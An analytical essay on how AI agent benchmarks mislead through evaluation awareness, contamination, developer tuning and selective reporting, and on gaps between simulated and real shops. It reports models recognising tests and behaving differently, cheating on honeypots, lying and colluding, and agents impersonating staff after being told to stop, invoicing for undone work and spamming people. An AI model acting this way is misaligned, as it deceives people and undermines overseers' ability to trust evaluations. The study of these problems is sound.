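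As cheema complains, the 43 per cent figure leaves out the most important information, which is whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, and by how much. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either. The figure includes transcripts where the model turned down a bribe because it feared a trap, as well as those where it took one because it thought nothing was at stake. Without an estimate of the effect, a reader can't correct the rest of the audit for it.

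It's hard to predict whether recognising a test will make a model behave better or worse. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that placed honeypots in four real production codebases, found that evaluation awareness usually suppressed scheming (covert action towards a goal the developers don't share), but some models schemed after recognising the test. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they think there are no real consequences. Claude Fable 5 reasoned similarly when it considered skipping a refund because its customers were simulated. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, which uses the same method, finds that the effect differs between models, so testers can't apply the same correction to every model's scores.

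Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but not to commit insurance fraud. Andon Labs speculated that the model drew the line by how easily someone could detect an act, regardless of the harm. If that is right, a successor that expects closer inspection would behave better in the simulator without giving more weight to its customers' interests.

Discarding every run in which the model writes that it is being tested would still miss many of the runs affected by test awareness. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any sign of this in its written reasoning. *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a study of 32,000 runs with six models, found that test-like features of a prompt predicted changes in refusals better than the models' stated suspicions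 did. No single added clause had a significant effect in that study, so the large effect of one line on Fable 5.2 may be unusual.

Filtering during training may not help much either. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which evaluation awareness rose even though examples showing it had been removed beforehand. If this is the default for models trained by reinforcement learning, as the speaker expects, recognition will tend to rise along with capability over the life of a series.

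Low cheating rates in recent tests are therefore hard to interpret. The security company Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. On Goodhart Labs' honeypots, Opus 5.5 had cheated three times as often as Fable 5.2. The models may have become more honest or better at noticing such scenarios, and the rates alone fit both explanations.

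Fable 5.2's cheating on the Terminal-Bench task suggests that it can often tell a honeypot from ordinary work. We therefore can't dismiss the problem by assuming that a model that suspects tests everywhere will behave well everywhere. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for something similar to that behaviour, namely that the model act as if the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test.

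To expose this problem, a tester can run every model with and without a line that announces the test, and publish both rates. A large gap shows that the model's behaviour depends on recognising the test, but a small gap is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the test even without the line.

### An altered twin

To find out how much a score depends on prior knowledge, a tester can build a copy of the simulator with different names and parameters, and keep it unpublished. In a copy of the bakery simulator, the shop sells noodles in another city, the prompt is reworded, and the elasticity is −1 instead of −2. The tools, run length and required skills stay the same. A model that relies on memory should do worse in the copy, relative to the original, than a model that relies on skill.

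The twin may simply be easier or harder, so the tester needs a control. A good one is an open-weight model trained before the original became public. In this invented example, both models score lower in the twin:

| Model | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained before publication | $600 | $540 |
| New model | $1,200 | $900 |

The old model was trained before the bakery was published, so its 10 per cent loss reflects the change in difficulty. With the same percentage loss, the new model would have finished with $1,080. It finished with $900, so the estimated benefit of prior knowledge is $180. If the twin instead lowers every model's score by a flat $60, the estimate is $240. A control with a score closer to the new model's would narrow the range, but strong models trained before publication may not exist.

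Even a clear gap doesn't prove that the model memorised the simulator, because changing the names can also remove knowledge that a good shopkeeper should have. A model that knows what a Snickers bar normally costs, or when San Francisco is foggy, can't use that knowledge if the twin sells invented sweets in an invented city. It is better to replace real names with other real names, and to change names and parameters in separate steps. If the score drops when only the names change, the model was relying on recognising the simulator or on ordinary knowledge of the names. If it drops only when the parameters change, the model may have remembered the numbers.

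Particular mistakes are stronger evidence than a lower total that a model is remembering the original simulator. With an elasticity of −1 and the other numbers unchanged, the best price in the twin is $4.50. A model that opens at exactly $3.50 in run after run, and gives no reason, is probably using the old answer. In a customer-service twin, the airline could allow changes to basic economy tickets. An agent that reads the new policy and still refuses them, citing the old rule, is answering from memory.

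Equal scores in the two versions do not show that prior knowledge has no effect. If knowing the price rule earns a model an extra $2,000 and caution about traps loses it $2,000, it will score the same in both versions even though its prior knowledge affects almost everything it does. Noise can also hide an effect. With a standard deviation of $2,000 between runs, as in the earlier example, a $2,000 effect reaches two standard errors only with at least 16 runs in each of the table's four cells.

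For Fable 5.2, order sizes would be more informative than the balance. If it placed larger orders and was less suspicious of its suppliers in a twin of Vending-Bench 2 that it didn't recognise, its caution in the original probably came from remembering that benchmark. If it was just as cautious in the twin, it might be cautious in general, or it might have recognised the twin as some kind of test.

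Giving the twin new names can hide which simulator it is, but a model may still notice that it is being tested, which limits what the twin can show about conduct. If cheating rises in the twin, the model's good record in the original was at least partly due to recognition. If cheating stays low in both, the model may be honest or may have recognised both as tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a way to locate the internal activity associated with test awareness and then strengthen or weaken it while the model works. With an open-weight model, a tester could run the same simulator at both settings and compare the conduct. For closed models, only the developer can do this.

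## Developers who tune their systems to the simulator

*Tuning* means deliberately changing a system, in training or in the scaffold, to raise its score on a known simulator. In the bakery example, a model that happens to have read an article about the price rule is contaminated. If its developer builds a copy of the bakery and trains the model there for thousands of simulated months, that is tuning. If the developer instead teaches the model to keep better accounts, its scores should rise in the bakery and on many other tests. A series should measure this kind of general improvement.

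It can be hard to tell whether training has improved a system's general skills or tuned it to the simulator. Petersson attributes Claude Opus 4.8's low vending-machine earnings to the loss of the business-skills training that its predecessor, Opus 4.7, received. Anthropic dropped that training, which also covered dealing with adversarial agents, because it had contributed to dishonesty. Memory problems probably explain part of the fall, since Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did much better with less reasoning, though still worse than Opus 4.7. The scores don't show what kind of training Opus 4.7 received. If it taught bargaining in general, Opus 4.7's score was a fair measure of its skill, but if it consisted mostly of simulated vending machines, the score was partly a product of tuning.

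### Training on the simulator or a copy

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. A fixed simulator already has the tasks and the grader, so developers can use it for training as well as evaluation. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) recommends using it for both, and reports that a realistic environment designed for evaluation also works well for training.

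Developers buy many such environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments for an Epoch AI newsletter. A replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Some environments resemble public tests. The company Prime Intellect, for example, offers bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

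Outsiders have already built a simulator much like Andon Labs' vending machine. In *AhaBench* (2026), an agent runs a vending business for 365 days and deals with refunds, phishing, machine faults and late deliveries. *AhaBench* tests models, but a developer could build something similar for training. A developer could also imitate a simulator without its original code. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict what an environment will return after each action. Other agents can then train using those predictions in place of the real environment. Published trajectories from a simulator could help a developer build this kind of copy.

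The same training environment may also reach several developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that American vendors have sold Chinese developers the same products they sold to American developers. If a vendor sold a copy of the bakery to five developers, all their scores might rise within a few months. A chart would show this as progress across the industry, and comparing the five developers would not reveal the cause.

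Practice on similar tasks can raise scores a lot. *SETA* (2026) trained agents in a large collection of command-line environments. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 3.6 to 12 per cent. The much stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved only from 40 to 43 per cent, with an uncertainty of 2.5 points. Neither result shows whether the models learned skills useful beyond such tests.

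Outsiders usually can't see what a model was trained on. The best clue in the scores is a jump on one simulator without similar jumps on comparable ones. Trajectories may also offer clues, since a model trained on the simulator may use unusual tools correctly from the first message or start every run with the same routine. But contamination can produce these signs too, so they don't establish that anyone tuned the model.

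### Adjusting the scaffold

A developer can also change the software around the model without changing its weights. In the bakery, it could add a tool that fits a demand curve to past sales and recommends a price. A model that would have charged $5 would then charge the ideal $3.50. The combined system is better at running this bakery, even though the model hasn't changed.

Smaller adjustments matter too, as the 25-point swing in Epoch AI's board-game test showed. A developer could try dozens of scaffold settings and keep the best one for its own model.

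Andon Labs runs every model in the same simple scaffold. In Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with the company's founders, Backlund explains that if they optimised a scaffold for each model, they would not know how long to spend on it or when they had found the best one. He accepts that the common scaffold may happen to suit a particular model.

A common scaffold stops developers from adding tools at test time, but they can still train a model to work well in it. *T1* (2026) describes a command-line agent tested on three suites that contributed no tasks to its training, although training and evaluation used the same software stack. The agent had no test answers to remember, but it could learn the format of the commands and replies.

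Scaffold tuning is the easiest form of tuning for outsiders to detect if the developer publishes the scaffold. They can read its prompts and tools, then run the same model in a common scaffold and measure how much the score changes. If the developer publishes only a score, outsiders can still test the model in their own scaffold, but they can't tell which adjustment caused any difference between the two scores.

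### Choosing which result to publish

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, runs each through Vending-Bench 2 five times and publishes the highest average. If all ten are equally good, their averages differ only by luck. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If each average has a standard error of $1,000, the published score will therefore be about $1,540 too high. In general,

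expected excess = *m*(*N*) × standard error

where *N* is the number of variants and *m*(*N*) is the expected highest value of *N* standard normal draws:

| Variants tested | *m*(*N*) | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $850 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $1,540 |
| 27 | 2.00 | $2,000 |
| 50 | 2.25 | $2,250 |

At GPT-6 Astra's cost of $810 a run, the 50 runs for ten variants would cost about $40,500. The excess from selection doesn't affect the trend if every developer always tests the same number of variants. But if developers tested one variant each last year and ten this year, selection alone would add $1,540, almost two months of progress at the record's recent rate of $822 a month.

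Variants usually differ in ability as well. Suppose their scores vary for three independent reasons, each with a standard deviation of $1,000: general business skill, skill that works only in this simulator, and luck. The total standard deviation is √3 × $1,000, or $1,732, so the best of ten will score about $2,665 above the average variant. On average, each source contributes a third of that, or about $890. Five fresh runs of the winner would remove the part due to luck but not the part due to simulator-specific skill, because they would use the same simulator.

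Choosing which run to report can have the same effect as choosing which variant to report. For Qwen3-8B, *SETA* compares the best run of the trained model with the best run of the original. A model's best run usually scores above its average, and these excesses cancel in the comparison only if both models had about the same number of runs and similar variation between runs.

Outsiders can detect selection by rerunning released models, but they need to rerun several. If each average has a standard error of $1,000, a fall of $1,540 from the published average to the rerun is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. An average fall of that size across eight of a developer's models would be about 3.1 standard errors. A consistent fall would be strong evidence that the published scores were selected, but it would not show how many variants the developer had tried.

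### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers can select variants there in the same way as on a fixed simulator, though the site isn't one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings, and a chatbot rated 100 points above another wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

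Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withdraw variants without publishing their scores. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them.

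LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, since the gap between their scores is only about 1.1 standard errors. But the gap also illustrates the critics' argument, because a developer could publish the score of 1,069 and withdraw the 1,052. LMArena denies that large companies had special access and says that any developer could test several variants if capacity allowed.

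They also dispute the size of the effect. LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points once each has 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulation, about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from ten variants in a summary. By the formula above, LMArena's estimate implies a standard deviation of about 5 points between variants, while Singh and colleagues' figures imply 27 and 65.

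LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains most of this difference. In it, LMArena says that the critics' simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena is right that a better variant deserves a higher rating, but a variant can be better at winning these votes without being better elsewhere, and fresh votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal that.

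Technology blogger Willison objected that the operators' first reply on social media had not addressed the withdrawn scores. Hiding these scores gives developers a reason to submit many variants and prevents readers from seeing how many attempts preceded a rating. Under its later leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) marks the rating of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which should remove most of the luck from the rating. LMArena still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the developer.

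Both sides had an interest in the outcome. The critics disclosed in their paper that several of them worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and the operators were defending their own site.

### Practising with the test's simulated user

Simulating the customer with a pinned open-weight model keeps the test stable, but developers can tune their agents against the same model. An agent may learn, for example, that this customer always gives an order number after a greeting, and so never learn to ask for it.

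Developers can end up training their agents with the same simulated user that a test uses, without aiming to exploit it. *AutoForge* (2025) describes agents trained on 1,078 tasks in ten artificial environments, with GPT-4.1 playing the users. GPT-4.1 also played the users in its evaluation on τ-bench and τ²-bench, following the official settings. The training tasks were new, so this is much milder than training on the test itself, but the agent still had more practice with the test's simulated user than a rival trained with another model.

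An agent trained with one simulated user may not be well prepared for others. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate real users, including those who withhold preferences or keep changing their requirements. They then froze this model and used it to train an agent. On each of nine simulated users not used in its training, this agent did better than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The second agent may have learned habits that suited only GPT-5.5, or GPT-5.5 may have given it less useful practice.

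To distinguish these explanations, a tester also needs scores with the customer used in training. Suppose an agent trained with customer X passes 85 per cent of tasks with X and 70 per cent with Y, while a control agent trained with neither passes 72 per cent with X and 68 per cent with Y. X is 4 points easier for the control but 15 points easier for the trained agent, so about 11 points probably come from practice with X. An outsider can run this test without seeing the training data, but has to guess which customer the developer used.

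### Drawing the simulator from a distribution

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that testing on a single public environment makes it easy for designers to tune their programs to it. In the standard test Mountain Car, for example, a program has to learn to drive an underpowered car up a hill. A designer who already knows the solution can put it in the program, which will then beat every program that has to learn it. More often, designers adjust their settings through repeated trials and gradually build their knowledge of the environment into the program without meaning to cheat.

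The group distinguishes *fitting*, which adapts a system to the whole range of situations in which people will use it, from *overfitting*, which adapts it to the test at the expense of that range. For example, if users want a model to run many different shops, training it to run shops is fitting, but training it to exploit one shop's sales formula is overfitting.

The group's remedy was to draw a new environment for each trial:

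*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*ₜ), with θ drawn from a fixed distribution

A new seed changes the bakery's random events *e*ₜ, but a new θ changes the rule itself. It might set a different price elasticity, delivery time or number of customers. The distribution of bakeries then stays constant over the years. This extends the idea of an altered twin from one new world to a family of them.

Whiteson and colleagues created variants of three standard control problems, including Mountain Car, by changing features such as the scale of the observations. They compared a program that adapted to the range of values it met with one that used a single fixed range wide enough for every environment. They tried 3,024 settings for each type of program on 25 environments, then tested the best settings for each on 100 new ones. The adaptive program did clearly better, and roughly matched a program that was given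 the correct range in advance. In a single environment, a designer could have found the right range by trial and error, and adaptability would have shown no advantage.

Later researchers applied the idea to video games. Procgen, introduced in 2020, has 16 families of games with program-generated levels, so a tester can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents with perfect training scores could do very differently in new conditions. It also found that adding randomness did not reliably prevent or reveal overfitting, so measures such as the sticky actions in Atari games may not be reliable safeguards.

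A distribution of environments makes scores harder to combine. A bakery in a busy city might earn ten times as much as one in a village, so a few cities would dominate an average in dollars. Whiteson and colleagues suggest, as one alternative, counting how often one model beats another in the same environment. If two models were equally good, one of them would win in at least 15 of 20 bakeries only about 4 per cent of the time. This method shows which model wins more often, but not how much more it earns.

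Developers can also tune to a known distribution. The group therefore proposed a secret version for competitions, in which designers see only a few sample environments. But it preferred an open distribution for comparing programs over many years, because a secret one's details would have to stay hidden throughout.

### When practice teaches transferable skills

A developer might reasonably object that models learn real skills by training in simulators, as pilots do. Some evidence supports this view. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents in 13,565 command-line environments with a controlled range of difficulty. The agents improved on Terminal-Bench and also on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix bugs in real software projects, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

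The result shows that broad practice can transfer. It is weaker evidence that training on a copy of one simulator would transfer, because a system trained on thousands of varied environments has less to gain from memorising any one of them.

Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show what would happen in the Arena itself. The experiment is still good evidence that training on data similar to a test's can raise scores on that test much more than on others.

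Evidence from image recognition is more reassuring. Researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test pictures for years, so many people feared overfitting. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested models on new pictures collected by the original method, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in almost the same order. The group thought that slightly harder pictures explained the fall better than overfitting did.

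This precedent applies more to selecting methods than to training them. ImageNet researchers chose methods partly by their test scores, but they were not supposed to train on the test pictures. A public simulator can generate unlimited training data, as Whiteson and colleagues point out, so it offers much less protection against training on the test.

Similar simulators can help separate general skill from tuning. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several that simulate businesses, including RetailBench (a supermarket), StoreBench (an online shop) and E-Commerce Bench (up to four online shops sharing a warehouse). Suppose past models whose vending balance rose by $2,000 typically improved by 8 points in the supermarket. If a new model gains $2,000 and 7 points, its improvement looks general. If it gains $2,000 but only 1 point, tuning becomes a plausible explanation, and the tester should look for mistakes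 specific to the vending machine.

The comparison needs several neighbouring simulators, because a developer may have trained on one of them. It also needs models from several developers to establish the normal relationship. Even then, a model may have learned to perform well on graded tasks in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic trained a version of Claude on its worst training environments and found that it also cheated on other graded tasks, but behaved much like the ordinary model on ungraded ones. Good results across ten simulators could therefore partly reflect skill specific to being graded.

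### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it limits | Cost in openness and reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Private simulator | Training on the simulator or a close copy | Outsiders can't inspect the rules or repeat the test |
| Limited submissions | Selection among many variants | Developers and researchers can run fewer experiments |
| Independent running | Special scaffolds and selected runs | Results depend on one tester's access and choices |
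| Disclosure of training environments | Claims that hide relevant practice | Almost none for testers, but developers give up trade secrets |

Keeping a simulator private gives the strongest protection against training on the test, but it also hides the simulator's faults. Outsiders found many of the faults in τ-bench and its successors because the tasks were public. A tester can partly solve this by letting a second institute inspect and rerun the private version.

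The simulator also becomes less private each time it is used. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models can collect every prompt that Arena visitors send to them. Likewise, running the vending machine for a year would send the instructions, tool descriptions, supplier emails and sales results to the developer's computers. A tester can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on its own machines. With closed models, it can ask the developer to promise not to keep the data, but secrecy over many years then depends on trusting the developer.

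It helps to publish one set of tasks for practice and keep another private for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first said that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. A correction said that it had also trained on the public test set. The reported scores remained informative because they came from a semi-private set on which it had not trained. For a simulator, the public and private versions could draw different worlds from the same distribution, so that outsiders could check the code but not the exact test.

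Limits on submissions require fewer resources. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each developer about three variants at a time and publishing every score. With a standard error of $1,000, testing three variants instead of ten would reduce the expected excess in the best score from $1,540 to $850, and scoring the chosen model on fresh runs would remove it. Limits work best with a private simulator, because a developer with its own copy can test a hundred variants before submitting any. They also make it harder for honest researchers to study how prompts and settings affect scores.

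An independent organisation that runs the tests itself can choose the scaffold and number of runs before seeing any results. If it publishes the code and logs, the tests lose little reproducibility. The tester still has to pay for the runs, and may depend on developers for early access or income. Backlund said that Anthropic was an early customer of Andon Labs for unpublished safety tests, although Andon Labs built the original Vending-Bench independently. Readers can judge such relationships only if testers disclose them.

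Disclosure leaves the simulator fully open, but outsiders can rarely verify what a developer reports. Developers also have a commercial incentive not to disclose. Barber and Denain found that exclusive environments cost four to five times as much as shared ones, and ChinaTalk reports that some developers pay this premium partly to keep their training methods confidential. A developer could still help, without revealing its whole training method, by briefly stating whether it trained on the simulator or a close copy, which model played the customers in training, and how many variants it tested before publishing a score.

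## Whether a trend in the simulator holds outside it

Suppose a tester has solved all of these problems: the simulated bakery has kept the same rules, scaffold and customers for three years, no model's training data has described it, no developer has trained a model on it, and each new model has earned more than the last. The tester can conclude that models are getting better at running this simulated bakery, but needs separate evidence that they are getting better at running real ones. Holding the other six inputs constant shows that the model caused the change in score, but the simulator is one of those inputs, so the improvement may depend on it.

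What the tester lacks is the gap between simulated and real performance, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* calls the benchmark-reality gap. Let *S* be a model's profit in the simulator, *W* its profit in a real bakery of the same size, and *G* = *S* − *W*. Between one model and the next,

change in *W* = change in *S* − change in *G*

In this invented example, the simulated profits are consistent with two very different histories:

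| Model | Simulated profit | Real profit if the gap is constant | Real profit if the gap grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $700 | $400 | $400 |
| Second | $900 | $600 | $450 |
| Third | $1,100 | $800 | $500 |

If the gap between simulated and real profit stays at $300, the simulator overstates every model's profit but still measures the $400 improvement correctly. If the gap grows from $300 to $600, the real improvement is only $100. The simulated scores are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which applies.

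A growing gap does less harm if it grows predictably. In the last column, each extra simulated dollar is worth 25 real cents, so a tester who knew that rate could convert the simulated trend into a real one. But someone would have to measure the rate in real bakeries and keep checking that it held for new models.

### Real shops

Anthropic describes Project Vend as a way to see how Vending-Bench results translate to the physical world. The AI-run shop, which the company set up with Andon Labs, opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office around the middle of 2025. At first the AI lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June that the shop was doing so well after six months that it had become slightly boring, and that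 after a year he doubted humans could do much better.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the simulated year. Gemini 4 Carbon earned $16,484, about a quarter of that. If this figure and Petersson's impression of the real shop are both right, models are closer to human performance in the real shop than in the simulated one. The evidence is thin, because Petersson gave no accounts to support the impression and the $63,000 is an estimate rather than a person's actual result.

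Another real shop failed at about the time the office shop became boring. In December 2025, two Claude agents ran a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal, starting with $1,000. Futurism reports that they bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that reporters manipulated the system into giving away its whole stock. The best simulated balance at the time was nearly $5,500, eleven times the simulation's starting cash. The published description of Vending-Bench 2 includes nothing like a newsroom working together to get free goods. The size of the gap between simulated and real results therefore depends on which real shop the tester uses for comparison.

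Andon Labs then moved to larger premises, renting a shop in San Francisco in March 2026 and opening a café in Stockholm in mid-April (Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026)). The San Francisco shop, Andon Market, had a budget of $100,000 and opened in April under Claude Sonnet 4.6, which failed to schedule staff for the opening (SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026)). About five months later, Slashdot summarised a newspaper report that the shop had no customers during a visit and was losing money fast.

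This loss partly reflects the cost of the premises. The rent is $7,500 a month, compared with $2 a day for the simulated vending machine. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance after a simulated year would cover just over two months of the shop's rent. The founders also said they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative.

Google's Gemini lost $6,000 in Stockholm before a GPT model replaced it, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. A busy café can still lose money, so the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* doesn't show that the café made a profit. A fair comparison would need separate accounts for the two models over similar months. These businesses differ in their models, costs, customers and length of operation, so their results can't form a series to compare with the simulated one.

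### Fifteen businesses with real money

Andon Labs came closer to a controlled comparison with Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), whose results it published on 5 December 2026. Three models each started five online businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a bank account, card payments, web hosting and email (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. The standard errors in the table come from the 15 separate results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page.

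| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $33 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

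A business that did nothing would have lost no money and beaten all 15, so the ranking mostly shows how little each model spent. A test can use real money and still be a poor measure of business skill. The differences are also noisy. Astra leads Fable by 1.3 standard errors and Fable leads Neon by 0.6, so only the gap between Astra and Neon is clear.

Fable 5.2 had finished twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, well behind GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are close relatives of the other two models here. On MMM-Bench, which uses real customers, Fable made 11 of the 12 sales. This apparent reversal is hard to interpret because MMM-Bench tests the ability to attract customers, which matters little for a simulated vending machine with passers-by. Every real sale came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into sales, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.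 At the human rate, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales.

The length of the test matters too, because a simulated vending machine may also show a loss after three days, when the agent has paid for stock it hasn't yet sold. Andon Labs could check this by reading the day 3 balances in its stored runs. Until someone compares equal periods, 15 losses in 77 hours don't show that the profits of a simulated year are illusory.

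An earlier test had even less power to rank models. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Together they spent about $360 on transactions, and running them cost about $2,800 in fees.

Its evidence on conduct is more informative. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. PYMNTS reports that the Stockholm café's agent impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, and did so again after the company told it to stop. In MMM-Bench, Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to enter a false one.

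These cases suggest that models sometimes deceive people even when they don't believe the people are simulated. They don't show that a simulator predicts how often a model will misbehave outside it, because nobody has counted the same kind of lie by the same models in both settings.

### Networks without defenders

AISI states that results from its first two cyber ranges, which have no defenders, don't show how models would perform against defended real systems. Zero Energy is more realistic, with automated protection on its computers, a single sign-on system and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Help Net Security lists what AISI says was still missing. The effects in the right-hand column are inferences from that list.

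| Missing from Zero Energy | Probable effect on the test |
|---|---|
| A security team watching for attacks, and any human or AI response | Easier than a defended network |
| Credential Guard and related Windows protections | Easier |
| Security patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier |
| Cloud identity services, which most organisations use | Unclear |
| Real users, whom an attacker could trick | Harder than a real network |
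| Old and neglected systems | Harder |

So the range could overstate or understate what a model can do to a real company. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices his organisation commonly sees.

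The lack of defenders could affect the trend in scores as well as the scores themselves. If each new model completes more steps partly by trying more attacks, it may also set off more alarms. Its score on an undefended range would then rise even though it might be no better at staying unnoticed in a monitored network. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests. Running old and new models on the same range with and without these defences would directly measure this part of the gap between the range and real networks.

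Some evidence comes from real software. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser and built working exploits for about $1,000 each, using patches that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Agents have also broken into live systems. In one case, which the evaluator METR investigated, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Such an incident proves that a real break-in is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate to compare with 12 completions out of 12 on Zero Energy.

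### Equal on an index, unequal at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own daily work. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, as Bogaart and colleagues report, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Epoch AI also gave six recent models tasks from its daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent. None of the six met the full standard on any task.

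The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the most important findings. Most benchmarks don't test for these weaknesses, because they state the problem exactly and a program can check the answer. In another Epoch AI exercise, a researcher applied a standard closer to that of real work, counting a task as completed only if the result was good enough that he would want to use it. One task was to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters.

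In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz offers a possible explanation for the 17-point difference. He finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness that an index of precisely stated problems would miss. He also reports mostly negative feedback from users. The piece is an informal collection of opinions, but it is consistent with the difference.

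The comparison is good evidence that the gap between benchmark and job differs between models. It can't show whether the gap is growing, because it covers only one point in time. If OpenAI's models have always lost 17 points more than Anthropic's between the index and the job, each developer's own trend is still sound, and only comparisons between the two developers are misleading. The size of the difference may also be specific to Epoch AI, because other employers have different tasks and standards.

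The best figures on growth over time come from inside a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests that agents were getting better at real work as well as at benchmarks.

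Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the well-known trend lines is growing every month. He cites the slow growth in the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time. A rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates supports him on that measure. Assuming that success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises, the 80 per cent length grew from about 13 minutes to 16, a factor of 1.3. On METR's software tests, AISI estimates that the length at the same level of reliability doubles about every 4.2 months, which would mean a factor of 3.2 over seven months. The length that OpenAI's agents complete half the time grew much faster than their 80 per cent length, from about 50 minutes to 130, a factor of 2.6.

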